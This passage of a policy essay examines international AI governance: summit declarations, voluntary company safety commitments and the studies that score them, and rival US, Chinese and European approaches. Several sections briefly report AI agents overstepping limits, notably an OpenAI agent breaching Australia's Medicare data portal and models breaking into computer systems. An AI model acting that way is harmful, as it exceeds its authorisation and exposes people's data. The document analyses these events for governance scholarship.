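| The danger | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" that might happen | "Serious risks", and AI systems that have already broken into real ones |
| Testing | Part of a developer's responsibility, at no stated point | Mandatory, before deployment |
| Outside checks | Transparency, with nobody named to check | Qualified independent evaluators with "sufficient access" |
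| Incident reports | Not mentioned | Shared reports of serious incidents |
| Capability thresholds | Not mentioned | A reason for states to meet |
| Institutions | Existing forums and a research network | Perhaps a new body to set standards and enable verification |
| Next step | A meeting in 2024 | No date |

The later text is more exact about when to test and who should check, and it adds incident reports and thresholds. But a company reading it still could not tell whether it had complied, because the leaders did not say which tests they meant, what result should stop a release, how much access is sufficient or which incidents are serious. On the three scales of legalisation, precision rose a little, while obligation and delegation did not change.

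Some of the progress also looks smaller when compared with other early texts. On the second day at Bletchley, leaders of ten countries and the EU met executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other developers. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of that session, they recognised the importance of bringing governments and developers together. Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore and the EU attended that session and joined the September 2026 call for testing.

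Thresholds for severe AI risks have a similar history. In May 2024, the Seoul ministers agreed to work towards them, and the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced proposals "over the coming months". In September 2026, 28 months later, the leaders still did not name a threshold.

### From catastrophic harm to "security aspects"

A second complaint is that the most widely endorsed texts have become weaker. The Bletchley governments wrote that "deepening our understanding" of the risks and how to address them was "especially urgent". The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026, in the version that the Council of the European Union circulated to member states, says only that "deepening our understanding" of "the potential security aspects" of AI "remains important". The word "risk" occurs more than a dozen times in the Bletchley text. Neither "risk" nor "harm"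 occurs in the New Delhi text, which uses "voluntary" ten times.

The change suited the United States. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, noted that New Delhi's emphasis on voluntary measures led by industry matched the Trump administration's positions. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, argued at the summit for regulating AI sector by sector and recalled that Vance had tried in Paris to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity". A sceptic would say that the summits regained American support by dropping what the United States objected to. The number of endorsing countries more than tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the declarations went from warning of catastrophe to treating danger as one aspect among others.

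The decline was not continuous. The Seoul ministers were more specific about severe risks than the Bletchley governments, and the September call came only seven months after New Delhi. Each host also chooses a theme, and India chose development. Still, Australia, Canada and Germany endorsed a text without the word "risk" in February and a demand for mandatory tests in September. If governments will endorse whatever text they are offered, their endorsements are weak evidence of what they believe.

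### The 2023 promises to the White House

The best-documented test of conduct concerns promises that companies made to the American government. In July 2023, seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, accepted eight voluntary commitments at the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

- test their models by attacking them, which developers call red-teaming, with both internal and external testers;
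- share information about dangers with governments and one another;
- protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- report publicly on what their models can and can't do;
- carry out research on risks to society;
- use AI to address major social problems.

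The promises were to last until regulation covered the same issues. Nobody was given the job of monitoring them.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They then looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had met each indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations. They agreed on about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. The two researchers disagreed mainly because the commitments were vague.

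The 16 companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, took the top six places and averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 for the other ten companies.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 got zero. The average is 17 per cent in the study's summary and 22.9 per cent in its results section, but only the lower figure fits the individual scores. The second-lowest scores were for rewarding outsiders who find flaws, where the average was 34 per cent and eight companies got zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test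 their models. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

The overall average somewhat overstates compliance. The highest-scoring commitment, on recognising AI-generated media, averaged 92 per cent partly because companies that made no sound or image models received full marks. Among the eight that did make them, the average was 84 per cent. The researchers were also lenient where the wording was vague. Meta, for example, received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting sexual exploitation.

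Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them, and that companies report within about six months on what they did. These recommendations are relevant again because companies agreed to another set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord, in September 2026.

### Who published a safety framework, and how good they are

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies made a promise that was easier to check. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) required each to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later: Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

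An early list in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, shows frameworks from 11 of the 20, including a draft from Elon Musk's xAI. Of the other nine, seven had published nothing, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, took a stricter view in the week after the summit and found that most of the original 16 had not met every part of the promise, including Meta and xAI, which had published something.

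Little has changed since. By December 2025, METR had added Nvidia to its list of companies with frameworks, leaving 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute without one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight defaulters among the twenty because it also includes IBM and Samsung. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. In July 2026, nearly a year and a half after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still found no full framework from Mistral or Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The index covers only nine companies, so it doesn't show whether the other four have published theirs.

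The existing frameworks vary a lot in quality. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, OpenAI second with 33, and Cohere last with 8. The median was 18 per cent. The criteria are deliberately demanding for such a young industry, so low scores were to be expected. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

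The detailed results show that the companies kept a lot of freedom. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without any measurable condition. Most wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause in development. Seven of the twelve made no provision for internal audit. Staff at SaferAI wrote the study, and SaferAI helped to write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third.

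Some companies have also weakened their promises. xAI's draft framework, published in early 2025, contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, a model whose hacking abilities exceeded those thresholds, and the final framework of August 2025 no longer contained them. Because xAI could remove the thresholds after crossing them, they limited the company very little.

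The retreat now includes the companies with the best records. The Seoul signatories had promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. By mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as they approached such limits, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors did. The institute's panel of seven experts gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute had organised. The evidence that these pledges weakened doesn't depend on the institute's grading, however, because anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones.

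### The Hiroshima code

The G7's code of conduct shows how a text can lose influence without anyone renouncing it. G7 leaders backed the code in October 2023. It contains 11 commitments, including one on protecting model weights, but companies did not sign it individually, as they had signed the White House promises. In February 2025, the OECD opened its reporting framework for the code, which gave outsiders reports to compare. However, companies choose whether to take part and what to write.

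Officials updated the reporting framework in May 2026, around the time of a meeting of the G7's digital ministers. A month later, the G7 leaders met at Évian in France and adopted nine declarations. Tanner and colleagues point out that none of them mentioned the Hiroshima process. The leaders did address AI at Évian. They had lunch with technology executives, including some from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral. They called for AI systems suited to the age of their users and for measures against AI-generated images of child abuse. They also discussed sharing information about incidents.

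One omission doesn't end the process, since OECD staff can continue the reporting scheme without a mention from leaders. But companies report voluntarily, and they do so partly because important governments are watching. The leaders weakened that incentive when they took up similar subjects without mentioning the code.

### A late report and a new set of principles

Incident reporting was one of the fastest-spreading ideas of 2026, but a case in Australia shows that it was far from settled practice. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that acts on its own with software tools, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects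 minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

In 2023 OpenAI promised to share information about dangerous capabilities with governments, and it earned one of two points in the study for doing so. But that point was based on an agreement with an American agency, and the promise set no deadline and did not say which governments OpenAI had to tell. It is therefore hard to prove that the company broke its promise, even though three months is far too long for a government whose health data are at stake.

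*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) sets out a three-part test of accountability: outsiders must be able to see what an organisation does, a competent body must be able to demand an explanation, and that body must be able to impose consequences. The test helps locate the failure in the Medicare case, where the information arrived late and no international AI text had given Australia a body to complain to. Albanese joined the September call, which included a request for shared incident reports, in the same month that the Australian government found out about the case. Rost also compares six existing arrangements for governing AI and considers the voluntary commitments of leading developers the weakest in design, though these are one analyst's judgments.

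The newest text in this series, the Dumfries House Principles for AI, dates from 4 December 2026. King Charles III presented the principles at Buckingham Palace to executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. They are named after the Scottish house where the king held a first meeting in September. One of them reads: "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms." The National reported that the principles, which have industry backing, are not designed to shape future regulation.

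A court could apply the phrase "foreseeable harms", which is familiar from negligence law, but without one, companies decide for themselves what they could have foreseen and what share of the responsibility is proportionate. The Bletchley governments had left similar discretion in 2023 when they asked for "context-appropriate" transparency.

### Promises that require no change

Even a promise that states keep may have achieved nothing. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states may keep their treaties because they mainly agree to what they would have done anyway. They were replying to scholars who had observed that states keep most of their agreements, although few carry penalties, and had concluded that enforcement matters less than people think.

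A deep agreement is one that moves states a long way from what they would have done without it. It requires more of each party, so each gains more by cheating and the others need a stronger threat of punishment. States that don't want to create such a threat tend to choose shallow agreements and then keep them. Their good record doesn't show whether a demanding agreement would survive without penalties.

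If companies behave in the same way, they should keep the promises that suit their business and neglect the rest. Some of the White House results fit this prediction. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they also do to sell them. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the next eight averaged 45 per cent, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments matched the first group's existing practices better. The Seoul promise also required little change from at least one company, since Anthropic had published its safety policy in September 2023, eight months before it promised to publish one.

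Other results fit badly. No company earned the point for helping the public understand AI, though doing so is cheap and good for a company's image. Companies have strong commercial reasons to prevent theft of their model weights, but they scored lowest on this, probably because they don't like to describe their security. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI all published their first frameworks or drafts in the days before the Paris summit. They might have written them eventually, but the timing suggests the promise made them do it sooner.

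Nobody can observe what a company would have done if it had promised nothing. Wang and colleagues ask for reports that would help answer that question, but no government has required such reports for the White House commitments.

### Replies to the sceptics

The broadest reply is that a norm can exist even when actors break it. Finnemore and Sikkink look for norms in the justifications that actors offer, and by that measure the retreat from pause pledges is ambiguous. A company that says it will stop only if its rivals stop has accepted that developers ought to stop in some circumstances, and has given a reason for not going first. Future of Life Institute researchers note that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all endorsed the option of a pause, provided that leading companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time and can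 verify it. Mistral's leaders, by contrast, have played down the risks and sometimes dismissed them, which is evidence against a shared norm.

Albanese's reaction to the Medicare breach is similar evidence from the government side. He considered the damage minor but still called the incident unacceptable, so he was objecting to the conduct itself. But if every failure produces an excuse, and every excuse counts as evidence for the norm, no conduct could count against it. Over several years, a real norm should make violations rarer or bring heavier consequences for them, and so far the frameworks have instead weakened the promise to pause.

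Defenders of the companies can also object that the scores measure only what companies publish. In the White House study, a zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and seven of the eight commitments did not oblige companies to publish any. A company might guard its model weights well and have good reason not to disclose how. Stelling and colleagues likewise assessed only what the frameworks contain. A company may also write a good policy and ignore it. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which promised to share its models' test results but released Grok 4 without the usual report on them. The scores therefore don't prove that a company's conduct is good or bad. This weakens the sceptics' numbers, but optimists still need evidence that conduct has improved.

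The most practical reply is that public promises give critics something to cite. METR, the Midas Project and SaferAI could hold companies to the Seoul promise because it named a document and a date. Nvidia published a framework after METR listed it among the companies without one, although other pressures may explain that. Lawmakers have used the promise too, and the EU and California now attach legal duties to such frameworks. The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement* reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a news agency the New Delhi commitments might not be entirely substantial. He thought the most important thing was that governments were making them at all. Five months later, Russell sat on the panel that failed three companies.

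A promise is more useful to critics when its wording is specific enough to check. In February 2025, for example, anyone could see that Mistral had not published the framework it had promised. A promise to provide context-appropriate transparency is too vague for critics to show that a company has broken it. The governments at New Delhi mostly took note of voluntary schemes, so they promised almost nothing that critics could hold against them.

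## The view that rival sets of norms are forming

Some observers see several sets of norms forming, each promoted by governments that want something different, whereas optimists and sceptics about governments' progress both tend to treat the declarations as attempts at a single set. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted such divisions before most of the present institutions existed. It forecast that there would be overlapping bodies with different members and that old disputes over the internet would carry over to AI. In those disputes, the United States left most decisions to companies, the European Union used law to protect rights, and China kept the state in control.

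Institutions can overlap without promoting rival norms. Two norms compete only if a government can't follow both, or if supporters of one disapprove of conduct that the other allows. A country can send officials to a training course in Shanghai and buy American chips without contradicting itself, but it can't make outside testing of AI models compulsory and also leave testing to the companies.

### The American case against global governance

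Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the New Delhi summit in February 2026 that "we totally reject global governance of AI", Telegraph India reported. He had already told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the UN would not dictate American policy, according to the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*. He returned to the Council on 23 September 2026, a day after Trump spoke against a "globalist scheme of control" at the General Assembly.

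One of several reasons the administration gives is that central control would slow adoption. In New Delhi, Kratsios warned that developing countries were falling behind rich ones in using AI and urged them to apply it in health care, education, energy, farming and public services, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In this view, bureaucracies would keep those benefits from the people who need them most.

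Another reason is democratic authority. Kratsios told the Security Council that Americans' elected representatives would legislate for Americans and other governments should do the same for their own people. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* quotes him as saying that a good future would come from sovereign nations, responsible companies and "free people who refuse to be ruled by fear".

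Kratsios also argued that the United States was already managing the danger. He said the government had worked with leading developers on testing, set up clearinghouses to coordinate fixes for security flaws, and clarified which existing laws apply to harmful uses. He therefore saw no reason to pause development or "constrain it with new global governance structures", according to Anews' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026). This argument depends on how good the American measures are, and they have gaps. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days' access to the most capable models before release, but Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not directly mention testing and gives the national standards agency only a consultative role.

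Trump added a competitive reason, telling the General Assembly that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and had to win. The Irish Times reported that after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, Trump told reporters that a country in the lead does not open up its technology to its rival. Any government could use the arguments about adoption and democracy, but this one works only for the country in the lead. If China caught up, the same argument would become a reason for Washington to want common rules.

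Chinese commentators consider the competitive reason the real one. In Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, the director of a cyberspace institute at Fudan University argued that the administration most fears losing its technological dominance and is much less concerned about the effects on workers and society. The article also says that the United States was one of only two countries to vote against the UN's scientific panel on AI in February 2026, and that US representatives said they would work with "like-minded nations" instead. The United States therefore objects to worldwide bodies with authority but is open to groups that it leads.

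### Pax Silica

The main such group is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. It aims to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Ten partners, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan, joined at a second summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 24. At the summit, the United States and 34 other countries also supported a pro-growth approach to AI in a statement on an "AI Opportunity Partnership". The United States and India had signed a bilateral agreement of the same name in February, which calls for an approach that is "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship", according to Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026*.

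A separate export programme offers other countries American AI as a package, or "stack", that can include products from those countries' own leading AI companies. A new World Bank fund is to help buyers pay, and technical volunteers are to help them use it. Kratsios presents this as "real AI sovereignty". He argues that a country gains independence by owning and using the best technology, and loses time if it tries to build everything itself. China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, criticised Pax Silica at the Security Council, saying that exclusive circles force countries to pick sides and help a few major powers to monopolise the technology.

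The number of signatories is weak evidence of belief in the American approach. Participants in the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise could not see what Pax Silica offered without a public plan. They thought many signatories wanted reassurance about access to American models, because Washington had just held up the release of one. The first funding round offers three grants of between $1 million and $50 million, starting with a pilot project in Panama's ports. A government might join to protect its chip supply while holding quite different views on regulation.

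### The Carolina Principles and the AI Prosperity Compact

The United States had more success in the G20, whose presidency it held in 2026. Ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, endorsed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies on 2 September. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that every G20 member had agreed. Business Standard noted that this included China and Russia, and described the document as a call to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI.

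The G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* has 24 points on research, commercialisation and adoption. None of them mentions new regulators, and the words "AI" and "safety" do not appear in the text. The ministers aim to "apply existing sector-specific regulatory frameworks to emerging technologies, where appropriate", and they want new regulation to "address gaps rather than duplicating existing protections". They also want governments to consider, when evaluating a rule, what people lose if a technology arrives late or not at all.

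These points favour existing regulators, but a government could set up a new one to fill a real gap without contradicting them. The accompanying ministerial statement, G20 (2026), is more mixed than the American speeches. The ministers support "risk-based" approaches and acknowledge the G20's earlier AI principles. They also call on members to preserve national sovereignty over emerging technologies "while allowing for engagement in international discussions". Kratsios made the same distinction at the Security Council three weeks later, when he accepted dialogue but rejected governance.

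*The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20, 2026), a companion text, is a form with a blank space for the signatory's name. Signatories promise, "on a voluntary basis", to invest in training and education for workers. The form sets no amount or deadline and requires no report, so almost any employer with a training budget could keep the promise.

As of 5 December 2026, G20 leaders had not adopted the Principles, which they were due to consider later that month at a summit at Trump's golf club in Doral, Florida. Only the ministers had supported the Principles, which would remain non-binding even if the leaders adopted them.

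China's agreement was probably more than a courtesy to the host. At about the same time, it accepted only part of a statement by G20 finance ministers because it objected to passages on trade imbalances and debt, according to MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026). So China was willing to hold out when it disliked the wording. That week, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster also accused the United States of using safety limits to control AI, and criticised Anthropic for denying China its most powerful models. The Principles did nothing to settle that complaint about access.

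### China's initiatives and its new organisation

China's programme began in October 2023, when Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a permanent body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and Xi promoted the idea to Asian and Pacific leaders that November. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters.

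Xi called WAICO an answer to the Global South, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), and UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended, described it as a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative. Chinese officials want every country to share in the benefits of AI and have a say in how the world governs it, with the UN at the centre. The consensus-based framework that Fu requested at the Security Council would bring national strategies and technical standards closer together and create "institutional guardrails" for peace and security.

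The founders included 12 Asian and 10 African countries, as well as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The full list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* also includes Nicaragua, and its Asian and African signatories include Indonesia, Malaysia, Kenya and South Africa. Eight more countries followed at the end of July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists them as Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam.

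By 9 November WAICO had 38 founding members, about a fifth of the UN's membership. China had just become the first to ratify the agreement, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

The organisation's powers look modest. In 2025 a senior Chinese diplomat, Ma Zhaoxu, said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. A year later, Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026) listed three tasks, which did not include writing guidelines. They were, in order, help with skills and technology; practical cooperation, including a service to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it; and support for the UN's role in governance.

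The two reporters describe WAICO as a platform for exchange that will place no unnecessary constraints on any member's AI development and will leave members free to work with others. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of mostly former Soviet states, also lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's functions. Standards could eventually restrict what developers build, but nothing in these descriptions suggests inspectors, penalties or tests before release.

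WAICO's founding agreement is a treaty that states ratify, so it is more binding in form than any summit declaration. But it covers the organisation's purposes, structure, membership and decision-making, and a treaty of that kind can bind states without requiring anything of AI companies.

Some of the participants whose views Tanner and colleagues summarise dismissed WAICO as an exercise in appearances, with few senior signatories, few African participants and no Western ones. They were right about the lack of Western participants, but ten of the 29 founders are African, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan among the signatories. They argued more convincingly that China has so far helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy. If so, WAICO may matter less for its texts than for the habits that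 come with using Chinese systems.

### Europe's law and the Council of Europe treaty

The EU relies on legislation. Its AI Act, which the European Parliament passed in March 2024, aims to protect fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law and the environment without hampering innovation. The Act bans some uses, such as social scoring, and sets stricter rules for uses that legislators consider high-risk. It therefore regulates most AI according to its use, though it also has rules for general-purpose models.

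In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027, through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus. Rules on transparency still took effect on 2 August 2026. The delay means other governments will have to wait longer to learn from Europe's experience whether strict rules for high-risk systems work.

Europe's other contribution is the Council of Europe's framework convention, which *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty* describes as a legally binding framework for states to preserve democratic values while promoting innovation. It is the only treaty that sets general rules for AI rather than creating an organisation. But by late October 2026 only the EU had ratified it, so it was not yet in force.

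The Biden administration signed the convention only two years before Trump and Kratsios spoke at the UN, which also makes it harder to describe the United States as opposed to all international rules.

### The three programmes compared

| | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Fast adoption, exports and an American lead | Wider access for developing countries and a larger role for the UN | Protection of rights, with room for innovation |
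| Binding force | None for Pax Silica or the Carolina Principles | WAICO's treaty binds states that ratify it, but has no announced duties for developers | The AI Act is law, with some duties postponed; the convention is not in force |
| Who decides | Each national government, with much left to companies and buyers | States, by consensus | EU legislators and regulators; under the convention, each party for its own territory |
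| What counts as risk | Late adoption, defeat by China, and misuse such as cyberattacks | Unequal access, monopoly by a few powers, and threats to peace | Harm to people's rights and safety, graded mainly by use |

The last row shows how easily the three can talk past one another. An American official sees a rule that delays a useful product as itself dangerous. A Chinese diplomat may see the danger as the product never reaching poor countries, or reaching them only on American terms. A European regulator is more likely to ask how the product affects the people it judges or monitors.

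### Overlapping members and shared words

Several countries and the EU have joined more than one of these camps, which suggests that the camps are not closed. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026, became a founder of WAICO in July and signed the September call for mandatory testing. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said that WAICO could become a leading institution for global AI. Kenya and South Africa joined both WAICO and the September call. The EU belongs to Pax Silica, endorsed the Carolina Principles with the rest of the G20, and joined the September call through the European Commission. Brazil, China, Indonesia and Russia, all founders of WAICO, also endorsed the Carolina Principles.

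These governments may see no contradiction between the programmes, in which case the norms are not rivals, or they may be keeping their options open while they can. None of the texts has yet required a country to give up anything important, so nobody knows whether Kazakhstan would leave WAICO if the United States made that a condition of access to American chips. Several participants in the July discussion worried that Pax Silica and WAICO together would encourage people to see AI governance as a contest between two camps.

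The programmes also share much of their language. G20 ministers and WAICO's founders both want AI to be "trustworthy". Kratsios and Xi both present their plans as help for countries that are falling behind. According to participants in the July discussion, Chinese AI law uses the categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk that appear in international scientific reports on AI safety.

"Sovereignty" is the clearest case of a shared word hiding a disagreement. Kratsios uses it to recommend American technology that a country runs within its own borders. Fu says that every country should be free to choose AI products according to its needs and the market, which would include Chinese ones. Both governments praise independence while competing for customers. They are rivals as suppliers, but they could still agree on how governments should behave.

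Technical standards could turn the commercial contest into a contest over norms. The American standards agency has begun work on standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, and WAICO's functions include harmonising standards among its members. Participants in the July discussion thought the two countries might split on this subject. A standard for agents could determine what records an agent keeps or when it must stop and ask a person. Once companies have built products around one standard, switching to another is expensive, so each government has a reason to get its own adopted first. Shaffer and Pollack expect states to turn to competing forums in this situation.

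### Who may check a developer

The best evidence for rival norms is disagreement over who has the right to examine a powerful model before or after its release.

In the American approach, the developer's own government oversees the model with the developer's consent. The June order expressly rules out compulsory licences, but in practice the government has gone beyond consent. The same month, it temporarily barred foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including access by close allies. American officials evidently believe that a state may restrict a dangerous model, but they want to make that decision alone.

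The EU's AI Act gives regulatory power to the European Commission, which can require information from companies that provide general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and impose fines. The leaders behind the September call also want independent evaluators.

China's answer is the least clear. Fu's request for guardrails implies some limits on states and companies, but a framework that requires consensus would give China a veto over any inspection. The Fudan scholar in *Global Times* suggests that Beijing and Washington exchange methods for evaluating frontier models and notify each other of major incidents. Both steps would be useful, but neither would give foreigners access to Chinese laboratories. In July 2026 a Chinese state research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, invited organisations worldwide to pool their tests and resources for evaluating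 models. The Paris Call, which China did not sign, relies on the existing network of AI safety institutes for much the same work. If the two efforts develop separately, a model could pass one group's tests and fail the other's.

Not all of these answers conflict. The American and European systems can operate side by side, because each applies in its own territory, and an American company that wants European customers can submit to European checks. Europeans are entitled to a law requiring these checks by Kratsios's argument about elected representatives. The Trump administration has not been consistent about this, since it has used tariffs and other measures to press the EU to relax digital rules that large American technology companies dislike.

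The leaders behind the September call want UN members to explore an international verifier with access to American laboratories, an idea the United States rejects in principle. No wording can satisfy both sides, although it can postpone the argument. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026), the journalist Ashley Gold described the White House and its allies as "lonely" in wanting AI to accelerate without ground rules from governments. The dispute over verification is between the United States and a group of mostly smaller countries, rather than between an American bloc and a Chinese one. China supports a UN framework but has not said whom it would let in.

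### Light regulation as a candidate norm

Gold's description fits the UN better than the G20. Three weeks before the speeches in New York, the United States persuaded China, Russia, the EU and others to endorse its approach to regulating new technology. "Governments should regulate lightly" is as much a candidate norm as "governments should require tests", though people who look for norms on AI safety may see the Carolina Principles as a refusal to make any.

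The Iranian news agency Mehr's *اجماع کشورهای گروه ۲۰ بر سر تنظیم‌گری هوش مصنوعی* argues that the Principles offer a common method and leave each country its own system of rules. Under this method, a government assumes that existing law is adequate and adds to it only after finding a risk the law doesn't cover. Officials must also weigh the risk of not adopting a technology. Mehr contrasts this with the G20 leaders' 2023 declaration, which stressed human rights, fairness, accountability, safety and human oversight alongside innovation.

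This candidate norm has some advantages over mandatory testing by the measures of Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle. It has a powerful norm entrepreneur in the Trump administration and an established organisation to work from. Both critical states for frontier AI have endorsed it, while neither has endorsed mandatory testing. The American tariffs on Europe resemble the material penalties that states use to press latecomers during a norm cascade, although they are part of a wider trade dispute.

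There is less evidence that governments believe in the Principles, which are full of qualifications such as "where appropriate" and which members apply flexibly. Australia, Canada, Germany, Türkiye and the European Commission joined the September call for mandatory testing only 19 days after the Chapel Hill meeting. The EU postponed its high-risk rules before the Principles appeared, so the Principles can't have caused this apparent move towards lighter regulation.

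Governments that endorsed both texts could argue, however, that it is consistent to regulate most uses of AI lightly and the most dangerous models strictly. The Principles allow new rules where existing law leaves a gap, and there may well be a gap for models that can break into computer systems on their own. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who attended the Chapel Hill meeting, told reporters that governments should regulate "practical and actual harm" and leave hypothetical harm alone. By then, AI companies had reported real break-ins by their own models. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology sovereignty, cited such attacks after the meeting and said that governments should prepare for these risks together.

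If ministers start to apologise for their new AI rules, or insist that the rules are not really regulation, that would be evidence that light regulation is becoming a norm in its own right, because they would be acting as if other governments disapprove.

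## How scientists' proposals reach negotiated texts

Much of the September 2026 call resembles what researchers proposed one or two years earlier, and optimists credit scientific reports with some of the agreement among governments on AI risks. The resemblance doesn't prove that the proposals influenced the call, because governments had other reasons to act in 2026, including break-ins by AI models and appeals from the companies that built the models.

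### Epistemic communities

In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas set out the standard account of how experts influence diplomacy. They do so through what he called epistemic communities, which are networks of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Members share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence and a practical aim. These communities have most influence when a problem is new and complex, because officials may not know what their country's interests are until someone explains the problem to them.

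Haas's best-known case is the effort to clean up the Mediterranean, which began in the 1970s and included governments hostile to one another. He found that the countries where environmental experts gained access to decision-making became the strongest supporters of pollution controls.

A proposal about AI safety can reach a negotiated text in four steps. First, researchers publish it in a paper. A larger group of experts then takes up the idea in a joint statement. Next, a report commissioned by governments gives the idea standing as evidence. Finally, diplomats write it into a text that every participating government must accept. The idea gains authority at each step, but more people can weaken it.

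Some ideas move from a paper to a negotiated text without the usual steps in between. In July 2023, academics, think-tank researchers and industry staff published a white paper that introduced the term "frontier" AI models, according to co-authors writing in Lawfare. The term referred to highly capable models that might be dangerous enough to threaten public safety, for example by helping someone acquire weapons of mass destruction. Four months later, the Bletchley governments were using the word for much the same models. They had also taken up the policy idea behind it, that the most capable models need separate treatment.

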